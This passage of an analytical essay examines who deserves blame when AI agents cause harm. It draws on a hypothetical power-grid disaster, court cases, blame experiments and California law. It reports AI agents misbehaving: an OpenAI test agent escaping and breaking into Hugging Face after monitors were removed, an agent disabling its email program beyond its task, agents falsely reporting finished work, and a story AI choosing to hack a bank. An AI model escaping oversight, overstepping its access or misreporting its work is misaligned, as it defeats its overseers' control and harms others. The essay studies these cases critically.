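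The later view gives a usable test for the directors. A director who thought the release too dangerous should have voted against it if there was any chance that two others would do the same, because her vote might have stopped the release and would have done little or no harm. A director who was certain to be outvoted has a better excuse for voting for the release, but she could still have recorded her objection or resigned.

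Executives usually deserve the most blame, because they decide on the release and can ask for any test result. They are also responsible for making sure bad news reaches them. Suppose a tester saw the three bad runs and a salesperson knew the agent would run a power grid, but nobody knew both. The tester and the salesperson may each have an excuse, but executives who ran the company in a way that kept those facts apart have a much weaker one. OpenAI's leaders arguably did this when their own staff had seen the agents' messages.

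Hilbert puts investors alongside developers at the first stage, where someone chooses the system's objective. That may be fair to a fund that has a board seat and presses for an early release, but it would be unfair to someone whose pension includes a few of the company's shares and who had neither control nor knowledge.

Most researchers can't decide whether to release a model, and many could say, like the weapons scientist, that someone else would do their job. Their contributions can also look too small to matter. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann, 2014) discusses acts that do almost no harm individually but great harm when millions of people do them. But a contribution that is small compared with the total may still be large. Suppose that releasing the agent carries a 1 per cent risk of killing 4,000 people, which is an average of 40 deaths. If a researcher could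 remove one hundredth of that risk with another week of testing, she would save 0.4 lives on average, which is a great deal for a week's work. So a researcher who sees the three bad runs and says nothing can't excuse herself by pointing out how many other people work there. If she reports them and her managers overrule her, she has a much better excuse.

### "A later person chose to do the harm"

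When someone uses an AI system in an attack, the developer can argue that the attacker made a free choice. Lawyers ask whether such a choice "breaks the chain" of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm. The corresponding moral question is whether the attacker's choice clears the developer of blame.

The last person to make a free choice isn't always the one to blame, as one of Parfit's cases shows. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save somebody else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man immediately, and Y does so. Y chose freely and Y's act kills the man, yet Parfit calls X "the real murderer". The case is far from that of AI developers, because X meant to kill and they don't.

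Blame depends more on whether the earlier party had reason to expect the later act and could have made it harder. For AI, Hilbert would ask how far the user's instructions determined the harmful result, and whether the user got around reasonable safeguards. An attacker who spends weeks tricking a well-protected model is just as guilty as one whose single plain request succeeds, but the developer has a good defence in the first case and a poor one in the second.

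Kierans and colleagues compare AI companies to the operators of nuclear plants, who remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the plant's security was inadequate. They conclude that AI companies should have clear responsibility for harm from their systems even when other people misuse them. But the plant operator is liable because of its poor security, so the comparison gives us a reason to blame developers with poor safeguards, not every developer whose system someone misuses.

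The hardest cases involve developers that publish a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. The developer can't watch for misuse or take the copies back. It can't predict which user will choose to try to kill people, but it can expect that, among enough users, somebody might. If each of a million people who downloaded the model had an independent one-in-a-million chance of attempting a mass attack, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63 per cent.

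Hilbert suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility for open models from the developer towards those who deploy and use them. He also thinks a developer should be less liable when someone else removes the safeguards. Shifting responsibility through warnings seems right when a business ignores them and harms itself or its customers. It works less well for deliberate attacks, because the attacker won't heed the warning and the victims probably never saw it.

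Publishing the weights may still be justified, because open models have benefits. Hilbert notes that they can help when closed models refuse a task on safety grounds. Much depends on what the model adds to an attacker's abilities. If equally capable weights are already public, another release may add little to the danger. The first developer to publish weights at a dangerous level doesn't have this excuse, and is also responsible for giving it to later developers.

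In the grid case, the later choice was the power company's decision to switch off human approval. The developer supplied that setting and knew that paying someone to approve every action is expensive, so it should have expected some customers to switch approval off. It could have locked approval on for power grids, or at least told customers about the three runs. If it did tell the power company about them, and the company switched off approval anyway, the developer has a better defence and the power company has a much worse one.

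## When does the fault lie with the deployer or the user?

A developer can test an agent on a copy of a power grid, but the power company decides whether to connect the agent to the real grid. The deployer usually sets the agent's task, access and supervision, and can also stop it. Hilbert treats deployment, the user's instructions and oversight after release as separate layers of human choice, with different people responsible for each.

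An experiment from early 2026 shows how much it matters what access people give an AI agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts and virtual computers, then had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. They distinguish the provider, which trains the model, from the owner, who writes the agent's instructions and sets its permissions. An owner can let an agent read a calendar without letting it change anything. In this experiment, the owners deliberately gave the agents broad access. The agents could run any command, some of them with administrator powers, and could rewrite their own instructions. In a dispute over confidential information, one agent disabled its email program because it had no tool for deleting an email.

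The poor judgement came from the model, but the owner had left out the tool and allowed the drastic alternative. The experiment was set up to find failures, so it doesn't show how common they are.

Hilbert compares the decision to stop an AI agent with a cyberbullying case, which established that parents have a continuing duty to supervise a child once they know about the child's harmful conduct online. Similarly, a power company that learns its agent has exceeded its permissions but leaves it running is more to blame than one that had no warning.

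### How the deployer's and user's shares change

When a user attacks people with an AI system, the deployer's share of the blame depends on who it allowed to use the system and what it allowed the system to control. Suppose the power company had dismissed an employee but forgotten to cancel his login, and he killed people by telling the agent to black out the region. He would be a murderer, but the company would still have to explain why his login worked and why the agent could cut the power.

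If the system does a legitimate job badly, more of the fault lies with the deployer, because it chose the job. A hospital that buys a cancer-screening program can check how often the program is wrong on the hospital's own patients, which the developer may be unable to do. A doctor who sees that a result makes no sense and acts on it anyway shares the fault, but a patient who believes the result does not.

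When an agent pursues a lawful task in a way nobody asked for, the user is often the least responsible, and the deployer's choices about access and supervision matter most. But a user can be careless, for example by telling an agent to cut costs whatever it takes. Employees may also start agents without permission. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that a company's lawyers and IT staff sometimes don't know an agent exists. Not knowing would excuse the company only if it had taken reasonable steps to find out.

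### The airline and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, though the reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but didn't get the money.

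In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had used "misleading words". But it argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

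Rivers held Air Canada liable because it had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not merely because it owned the chatbot. He also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another, so the user was not at fault. The decision is a weak precedent for a catastrophe, since little money was at stake and Air Canada offered hardly any evidence. Rivers also did not have to decide the liability of whoever built the chatbot.

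### The driver and the car maker

George McGee was a much less careful user. On 25 April 2019 he was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled with the victims' side, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards \$242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s \$243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the jury set compensation at about \$129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly \$43 million. The jury added \$200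 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about \$243 million.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate \$243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the company was urging the appeals court to throw the verdict out.

Tesla says McGee alone caused the crash. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car in 2019 would have stopped. McGee admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. The victims' side replies that Tesla misled him about how safe Autopilot was, as Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo \$243M Crash Verdict*. At trial, they also faulted Tesla for letting Autopilot run on that road, not properly checking that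 drivers were watching, and not making the car brake for obstacles outside its lane.

McGee's recklessness doesn't clear Tesla, because two parties can both be at fault. Tesla's better argument is that a different design wouldn't have changed the outcome. That is plausible for the braking, since McGee was pressing the accelerator. It is less convincing for the other two features, which would have taken effect earlier. A driver who couldn't use Autopilot on that road might never have felt safe enough to look for his phone. Tesla calls this speculation, and there is no way to test it.

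A deployer usually decides where a system may operate and how closely someone must watch it. Tesla kept much of that control through the car's software. A maker that does this takes on some of the deployer's responsibility as well as its own.

The jury's percentages determine how compensation is divided and are a poor measure of blame. McGee's 67 per cent share would come to about \$86 million. Tesla owes nearly three times that, even though the jury found McGee twice as responsible, because it was also ordered to pay separate punitive damages. The outcome also depended on who was hurt. According to Marquette, a driver who was 67 per cent responsible and sued Tesla over his own injuries would collect nothing in most states, however bad Tesla's design was.

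### The nearest human

McGee only had to look at the road, but some operators take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

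One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a valve jammed open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. The operators had to judge the amount of water in the reactor by the level in a tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted, and a front-page headline two weeks later blamed the accident "primarily on human error".

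Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on false information from a control room that somebody else had designed. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and chose not to shut the reactor down. They had also saved time and money by having staff cut corners when testing the valves. Focusing on the operators made it easy to overlook these earlier decisions.

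The engineer in the grid case is in a similar position. An inquiry could truthfully report that the engineer had 90 seconds to stop the agent and didn't. But the report would be a bad one if it left out that the power company had removed a safeguard, the person who approved each action, and had given the engineer only those 90 seconds to do that person's job.

Not every operator has this excuse, though. An engineer who could have stopped the agent in time but was playing a game on their phone would deserve blame, as McGee did.

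### What real control would require

Writers on autonomous weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control" to distinguish a person who can direct or stop a machine from one who is merely present. They disagree about how to define it, but we can work out what the engineer would have needed to have that control.

The engineer would first need instruments that showed what the agent was doing without relying on the agent's own account. In several cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent reported finishing a task when the computer showed that it hadn't. The engineer would also need time to understand the problem and enough practice to recognise it under pressure.

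They would need the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager, and protection from being fired over a false alarm. Stopping the agent would also have to leave the grid in a safe state. A stop button can be dangerous if operators lack good information. At Three Mile Island, the operators switched off the pumps that were cooling the reactor.

Switching human approval back on might not be enough either. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checking would take more than eight hours without a break, and most people would start clicking "approve" long before the end. It would be better to let the agent do harmless things alone and require careful approval for anything that could cut the power. If the company couldn't manage even that, it could have given the agent no access to the switches, so that no engineer would have to catch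 it in 90 seconds.

The power company, or the developer that designs the controls, is responsible for all of these decisions. If those decisions leave an operator without the means to intervene, the company or developer is mostly at fault for the failure to intervene.

### The school in Minab

Armed forces are deployers too when they use AI to help choose targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12 (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). The US military was using Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, which used Anthropic's Claude to help rank targets. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives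 asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

Most of the evidence so far points to human error. The school stood on land that had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said that human analysts had missed the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) relays a Bloomberg report on its findings. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

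Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. If so, people in the US military made the decision to strike. The public reporting doesn't establish that an AI system made it.

That doesn't settle whether the military used AI responsibly. The inquiry reportedly also identified rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once and, according to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would have gone over the targets in the day or two before, so the figure doesn't mean that anybody had only 86 seconds to check the school. But a commander who uses software to attack more targets faster also has to make sure each one is still checked properly.

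Blaming "humans" is also too vague, because the people involved had different roles. The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 may have done nothing wrong. The people responsible for the databases could have connected them, and commanders could have insisted that old targets be checked again. Albergotti suggests that AI might even have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. If so, the military had tools that could have caught the mistake and failed to use them for that purpose.

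### Can a contract move the blame?

AI providers can try to use contracts to settle who is responsible for mistakes. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the largest has updated its commercial terms so that business customers are "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Air Canada tried to rely on contract terms against Moffatt but never gave them to the tribunal, which therefore didn't have to decide whether they would have protected the airline.

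A contract can settle which of two companies bears a loss, within limits that courts set. It can't take away the rights of people who never signed it, such as the 4,000 people who died in the grid case. Blame depends on what each company knew and was able to do, and a contract can't change that. Suppose a babysitter signs a form accepting sole responsibility for a child, but the parents don't mention the child's severe nut allergy, and the babysitter serves peanut butter. The form might help the parents in a dispute over the hospital bill, but it wouldn't make them blameless.

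Contracts can still affect blame indirectly by assigning duties. If the power company had promised in its contract to have a person approve every action, it would be more to blame for switching approval off, because it would also have broken that promise.

A clause that only says "solely responsible" doesn't do this. It gives the customer no test results and no better way to supervise the system, and a small business may be unable to negotiate it away. If the developer in the grid case had added the clause because of the three bad runs, the clause would even be evidence against the developer, because it would show that the developer knew about the danger and protected itself without warning its customer.

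## Whom do people blame when an AI causes harm?

People don't always blame whoever is at fault for a disaster, and they sometimes blame someone who did nothing wrong. Researchers have started to study whom ordinary people blame when an AI system causes harm, mostly by asking volunteers to read a short fictional story and judge the characters.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments, each with between 50 and 160 British and American participants. In the basic story, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated how much Brown and the AI each caused the loss and how much each was to blame. They gave each rating on a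 separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

### One bank hack, several versions

Carro and Lagnado then varied how much the AI decided. In one version Brown orders it to hack the bank. In another he only talks about his political ambitions, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence. A later experiment added the AI's developer. These are the average blame ratings:

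| Version of the story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The AI sets its own goal and chooses to hack | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| Brown orders the hack, and the developer had ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money, the AI chooses to hack, and the developer had tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

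Ratings of causal responsibility followed much the same pattern. The largest change came when the AI, rather than Brown, chose the method. Brown's blame understandably fell, since he no longer asked for anything unlawful. More surprisingly, giving the AI a goal of its own made almost no further difference. An AI that robs a bank to gain power seems much more sinister than one that takes an errand too far, and Brown, who only talked about his plans, seems to have done nothing wrong. Yet he still scored 49. Perhaps participants didn't want to excuse the only person in the story.

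Another experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI told Brown to make money and Brown decided to hack the bank. Participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same decision. When one of them ordered the hack and the other carried it out, Brown's rating was about 87 in either role, while the AI's was 57 for giving the order and 47 for obeying it. So participants did blame the AI, but they blamed a person more for the same act.

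### Adding the developer

In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer found in testing that its system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other version, the developer had not tested the system properly, and Brown went grocery shopping while the system worked unsupervised.

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, and in the second they blamed it more than the AI that did the hacking. Brown's blame score in the second version was 36, compared with 50 in the same story without a developer, even though he now looked more careless. The AI's score did not fall significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human to the story reduces the blame on other humans but not on the AI.

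The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. It comes from comparing separate experiments whose stories also differed in other ways, since the later one left out Brown's political ambitions. The fall in his blame was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The high scores for the developer are more convincing because they don't depend on that comparison.

The developer scored about the same whether it had ignored a warning or failed to look for one. Lawyers would probably call the first reckless and the second negligent, and most people would probably say recklessness is worse. But the story with the ignored warning also had a criminal user, who may have drawn some of the blame. Neither story has both a developer that ignored a warning and a customer that set a lawful task, as the grid case does.

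### Where the machine's share goes

A court can't order an AI system to pay, so a jury that assigns part of the fault to one has to decide what to do with that share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 199 American mock jurors. They taught the participants a simplified legal test, under which a party is at fault if its lack of care made a difference to the outcome and led to foreseeable harm. Each participant then read two of four stories about a \$100,000 loss and divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself.

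About 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The share varied a lot between stories:

| Story | Judgements that gave the AI any fault |
|---|---|
| An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers | 39.6% |
| A man asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes his neighbour's business records from their shared server | 37.1% |
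| A scammer uses a fan's fake recordings of a woman's voice, only one of them made with AI, to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped | 15.6% |
| A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI system's warning to see a doctor and follows a friend's advice to fast | 9.5% |

The researchers wrote the last two stories so that the AI company had not contributed to the harm. Some participants still blamed the AI, which suggests that a few people will blame an AI simply because it is in the story. The form also listed the AI as a party, which may have encouraged them to blame it.

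One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted records because it acted "without checking with anyone first", a complaint people often make about a careless colleague. But participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the one in the story. The correlations were about 0.1, too weak to distinguish from zero. Two-thirds of participants rated the systems they used as having no capacity for pleasure or pain. The participants apparently didn't share many philosophers' view that blame requires feelings.

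Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had divided the fault for the leaked novel identically, giving 10 per cent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. The first moved the AI's 15 points to the company. The second raised the other three shares roughly in proportion. The third cut the company's share to 30 per cent and raised the author's to 25 and the editor's to 45.

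How often blame "leaked" from the AI to the victim or user therefore depends on where it should have gone. If the company should take all of the AI's share, some leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent. If it is enough for everyone else's share to rise in proportion, the figure is 27 per cent. The second figure is better evidence that removing the AI helped the company at other people's expense, because it excludes people who kept the proportions they had already chosen. It may still be too high, because some participants may just have changed their minds, and no comparison group repeated the task with the option to blame the AI.

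These changes could cost victims money. Where courts reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault, the third participant's answer would cost the author \$15,000 more than the first's.

The study also tested whether jurors adjust their findings to change who pays. Some participants learned a rule with a cut-off, such as one that gives victims nothing if they are at least 50 per cent at fault, and saw the payments on screen as they entered their answers. They moved across the cut-off in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without one. One participant reduced a victim's share of the fault from 50 to 49 per cent but otherwise repeated the same reasons.

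### Blaming the machine as an excuse

Earlier experiments, several of which Nguyen and colleagues summarise, disagree about whether people blame machines more or less than humans. In 2020, Awad and colleagues found that when a human driver and an automated system shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated system less than the human. In 2021, Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations they tested. Blame seems to depend a lot on what each driver does in the scenario people are given.

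People may also blame AI to spare themselves. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people who saw a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable, according to Carro and Lagnado. This would help anyone looking for an excuse, but it doesn't show that people see a mind in AI because they want an excuse. The mock-juror study found almost no link between blame and seeing a mind in AI, but it asked about the AI systems participants used themselves, not the one in the story.

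Neither of the 2026 experiments can settle this, because participants were judging strangers and had nothing to lose. The engineer in the grid case, or an executive who had approved the agent's release, would be under much more pressure to blame the machine. Organisations sometimes do this, as when Air Canada tried in a legal dispute to treat its chatbot as responsible for its own words, but one case is weak evidence of how common it is.

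### Who should act, according to experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing 24 risks from AI, ranging from privacy violations to cyberattacks and new weapons. The study ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and can revise their own.

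On a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and so did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. The paper describes deployers' responsibility as "moderate to high" for many risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received ratings of 2 to 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

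These ratings mainly concern forward-looking responsibility, meaning who ought to prevent harm, rather than whom to blame afterwards. They also combine a group's duty to act, its ability to act and its contribution to the harm. A government might score 5 because it could pass a law, even if it had done nothing to create the danger. The ratings become relevant to blame only if a group then neglects its duty.

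The panel's members specialise in AI risks and may worry about them more than other experts do, and for some risks only a few dozen of them gave ratings. Still, the study covers catastrophic dangers, which the experiments don't.

### From a short story to a real disaster

The losses in the experiments were \$100,000 or millions of dollars, and nobody died, so the results don't show how people would divide the blame for 4,000 deaths. People might want to find a culprit much more strongly, and grieving families would be less willing to accept that a machine had done it.

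The stories also state facts that a real inquiry would spend months trying to establish, such as whether better testing would have revealed the problem. Participants answered alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers on both sides and argue with one another. All the mock jurors had university degrees. The company in their stories had developed and deployed the AI itself, so the study doesn't show how people would divide fault between a developer and a power company.

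Even perfect data on whom people blame wouldn't settle who deserves it. If most philosophers are right that present AI systems can't be at fault, the AI's average blame score of 74 reflects a mistake. Participants may also have used "blame" loosely, as people do when they blame the weather, since the AI's scores for cause and blame were often close. Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap because people still held humans responsible. But such a gap is a problem partly because people are ready to blame someone, so their readiness to do so can't be evidence that the gap doesn't exist.

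### Juries, voters and press releases

The results still matter because juries decide real cases. Nguyen and colleagues told participants that the AI couldn't be at fault, but not who should answer for what it did. If a judge told a jury only that much, some jurors might shift the AI's share of the blame to the victim. Where the law makes a company answerable for its AI, the judge could tell the jury so. One participant had already reached that view: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

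Political blame will depend largely on what the public knows about the developer. In the first version of the bank story, participants had no developer to blame. Once they learned what the developer had done, they blamed it as much as anyone else, or nearly as much. If early news reports on the grid case mentioned only the agent and the engineer who had 90 seconds to stop it, readers would have little reason to ask about testing. The engineer could then become a moral crumple zone, and voters might demand better-trained operators even though the more serious failure was the decision to release the agent.

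How a company describes its AI can affect whom people blame. In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado retold the story in which Brown only asks for money, but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown's actions were the same, but his average blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single system. This too compares separate experiments, but the difference is much larger than the one from adding a developer. If a company described its AI as a "planning module" and an "execution layer" after an accident, people might blame the users less, even if the description was accurate.

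A developer would probably protect itself more by keeping quiet about its tests than by calling its system autonomous. The story with the untested system said that the AI had chosen to hack the bank "autonomously", and participants still gave the developer 82. OpenAI's statement that no human directed the attack on Hugging Face was true, but someone who heard only that wouldn't know about the missing monitors.

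## What would a court decide under present law?

Any lawsuit or prosecution over harm done by an AI agent has to be about what people and companies did. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an audience in Washington in October 2026 that lawyers would pursue the company, not the model (Keith 2026, *Panel*). Before the Hugging Face break-in, no court had dealt with an agent that escaped from a test, so any prediction has to start from older rules. Those rules vary from place to place, so we assume that the grid case happened in California, except where we discuss European law.

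### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury that the law recognises.

If Hugging Face changed its mind and sued OpenAI, duty would probably be the easiest of these to prove. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). A company that has AI agents practise attacks on software would struggle to argue that it owed no care to others on the internet. Injury is less certain, because Hugging Face lost some data and a lot of its engineers' time, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. Hugging Face's lawyers would therefore stress that the agents had tampered with its machines.

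The main dispute would be over precautions. Weil wrote in July that Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI had been unreasonable to relax the models' safeguards. He thought even this argument might fail, given what OpenAI knew and the benefits of such testing. Reports published in August gave a plaintiff better arguments. OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert in June, and the company restarted the tests on 7 July without the monitors it used elsewhere. A jury could find that careless even if it thought OpenAI was right to switch off the classifiers. OpenAI's own estimate that the monitors would have raised the alarm in time would help prove causation, though OpenAI could reply that the estimate was for improved versions of the monitors.

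Most victims will know far less. As Weil points out, a plaintiff first has to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing an advanced model, when even developers can't verify that a model is aligned. The plaintiff then has to prove that the developer fell short, using evidence that the developer holds. American plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents, but a judge may dismiss the suit before they have seen any. In the grid case, the families might know only that an agent cut the power. Unless someone revealed the three bad test runs, their lawyers might not know what to ask for.

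With the test runs in evidence, the families would have a strong claim against the developer. They would still have to show that more care would have made a difference, for example that the power company would have kept requiring human approval if the developer had warned it.

The power company's carelessness looks easier to prove, but the company might argue that it owed some of the victims no duty. During the New York blackout of 1977, a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court ruled that the power company, Con Edison, owed him no duty, because the landlord was the customer for the electricity on the stairs. The court wanted to limit the company's liability, even though other plaintiffs had already proved that Con Edison was grossly negligent. California's courts don't have to follow this ruling, but a judge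 facing 4,000 claims might be tempted to.

### The second incident

Negligence depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger, and this gets easier to prove with each incident. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP (in The Straits Times) that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent if sued over the July attack, but that companies responsible for later attacks could not. Proving that somebody could have anticipated those attacks "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he said.

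Calo's point also applies within a single company. OpenAI's staff had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, so the July escape was arguably the company's second. The developer in the grid case also had a warning from the three test runs.

A developer could reply that earlier incidents made only similar harms foreseeable. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, it is hard to call a break-in by an AI agent a surprise, but nobody died in that incident, and a fatal power cut is a different kind of harm. This reply would be weak if the developer had sold the agent to run a power grid, because a power cut is the obvious danger of losing control of a grid.

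### California's ban on one excuse

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces the full text. In the grid case, the law would apply to both the developer and the power company.

The law was largely a precaution. The Senate's analysts knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, and the attempt they cited, by Air Canada, had failed in Canada. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system. Legislators responded in September 2025 with an amendment making clear that defendants can still present evidence on causation and on whether the harm was foreseeable, and can still blame another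 person or company.

So the developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent had made its own decision. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen that decision, and that the power company had switched off human approval. To a jury, "nobody could have foreseen what it did" may sound a lot like "it acted on its own". Judges will have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments.

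AB 316 also doesn't make anyone liable, so a plaintiff who can't prove negligence still loses. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". If a juror thinks the AI was partly at fault, the law doesn't specify who should be assigned the AI's share, so some of it could still end up with the victim, as it did among the mock jurors.

### Liability for employees

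The rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs doesn't currently apply to AI agents, because they have no legal duties to breach, but it does apply to the employees who work with them. If OpenAI's on-call staff were careless when they advised in June that the test need not stop, OpenAI is liable, however careful its executives were. Likewise, if a jury decided that the engineer in the grid case should have stopped the agent within 90 seconds, the power company would normally have to pay instead of the engineer, though the public might still be angry with the engineer.

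### Is an AI model a product?

A victim who can't prove carelessness may be able to sue over a defective product. American product liability traditionally covers physical goods and excludes services, and software doesn't fit neatly into either category. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says services aren't products, but its notes report that many commentators have urged courts to treat software as a product.

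The leading case on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app and killed himself at 14. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss the suit. She ruled that the app was a product for claims about flaws in its design, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged design flaws included a lack of age checks. Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and substantially helped integrate it into the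 app.

Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* criticises both parts of this ruling. Goldman, a law professor, thinks no one can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app says, which he considers constitutionally protected speech. He also worries that the ruling could make anyone who supplies a model liable for whatever other companies build with it.

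His objection about speech is plausible for a chatbot but weak in the grid case, where the families complain about an agent that cut the power. His worry about suppliers is more relevant. If the power company had bought its agent from a firm that used another developer's model, the families might try to sue that developer too. But *Garcia* involved alleged close cooperation between the companies, so merely selling access to a model might not be enough.

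*Garcia* is also a weak precedent. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway never decided whether the app was defective. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still treats the case as part of a trend, because Conway reasoned much as judges had in suits over addictive social media.

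OpenAI is contesting the point in another federal court in Florida, where survivors and victims' families have sued over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026 it argued that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those as well.

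Product liability would be of little use to Hugging Face even if every AI model counted as a product. The rules mainly cover goods that reach the market, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not sold to anyone.

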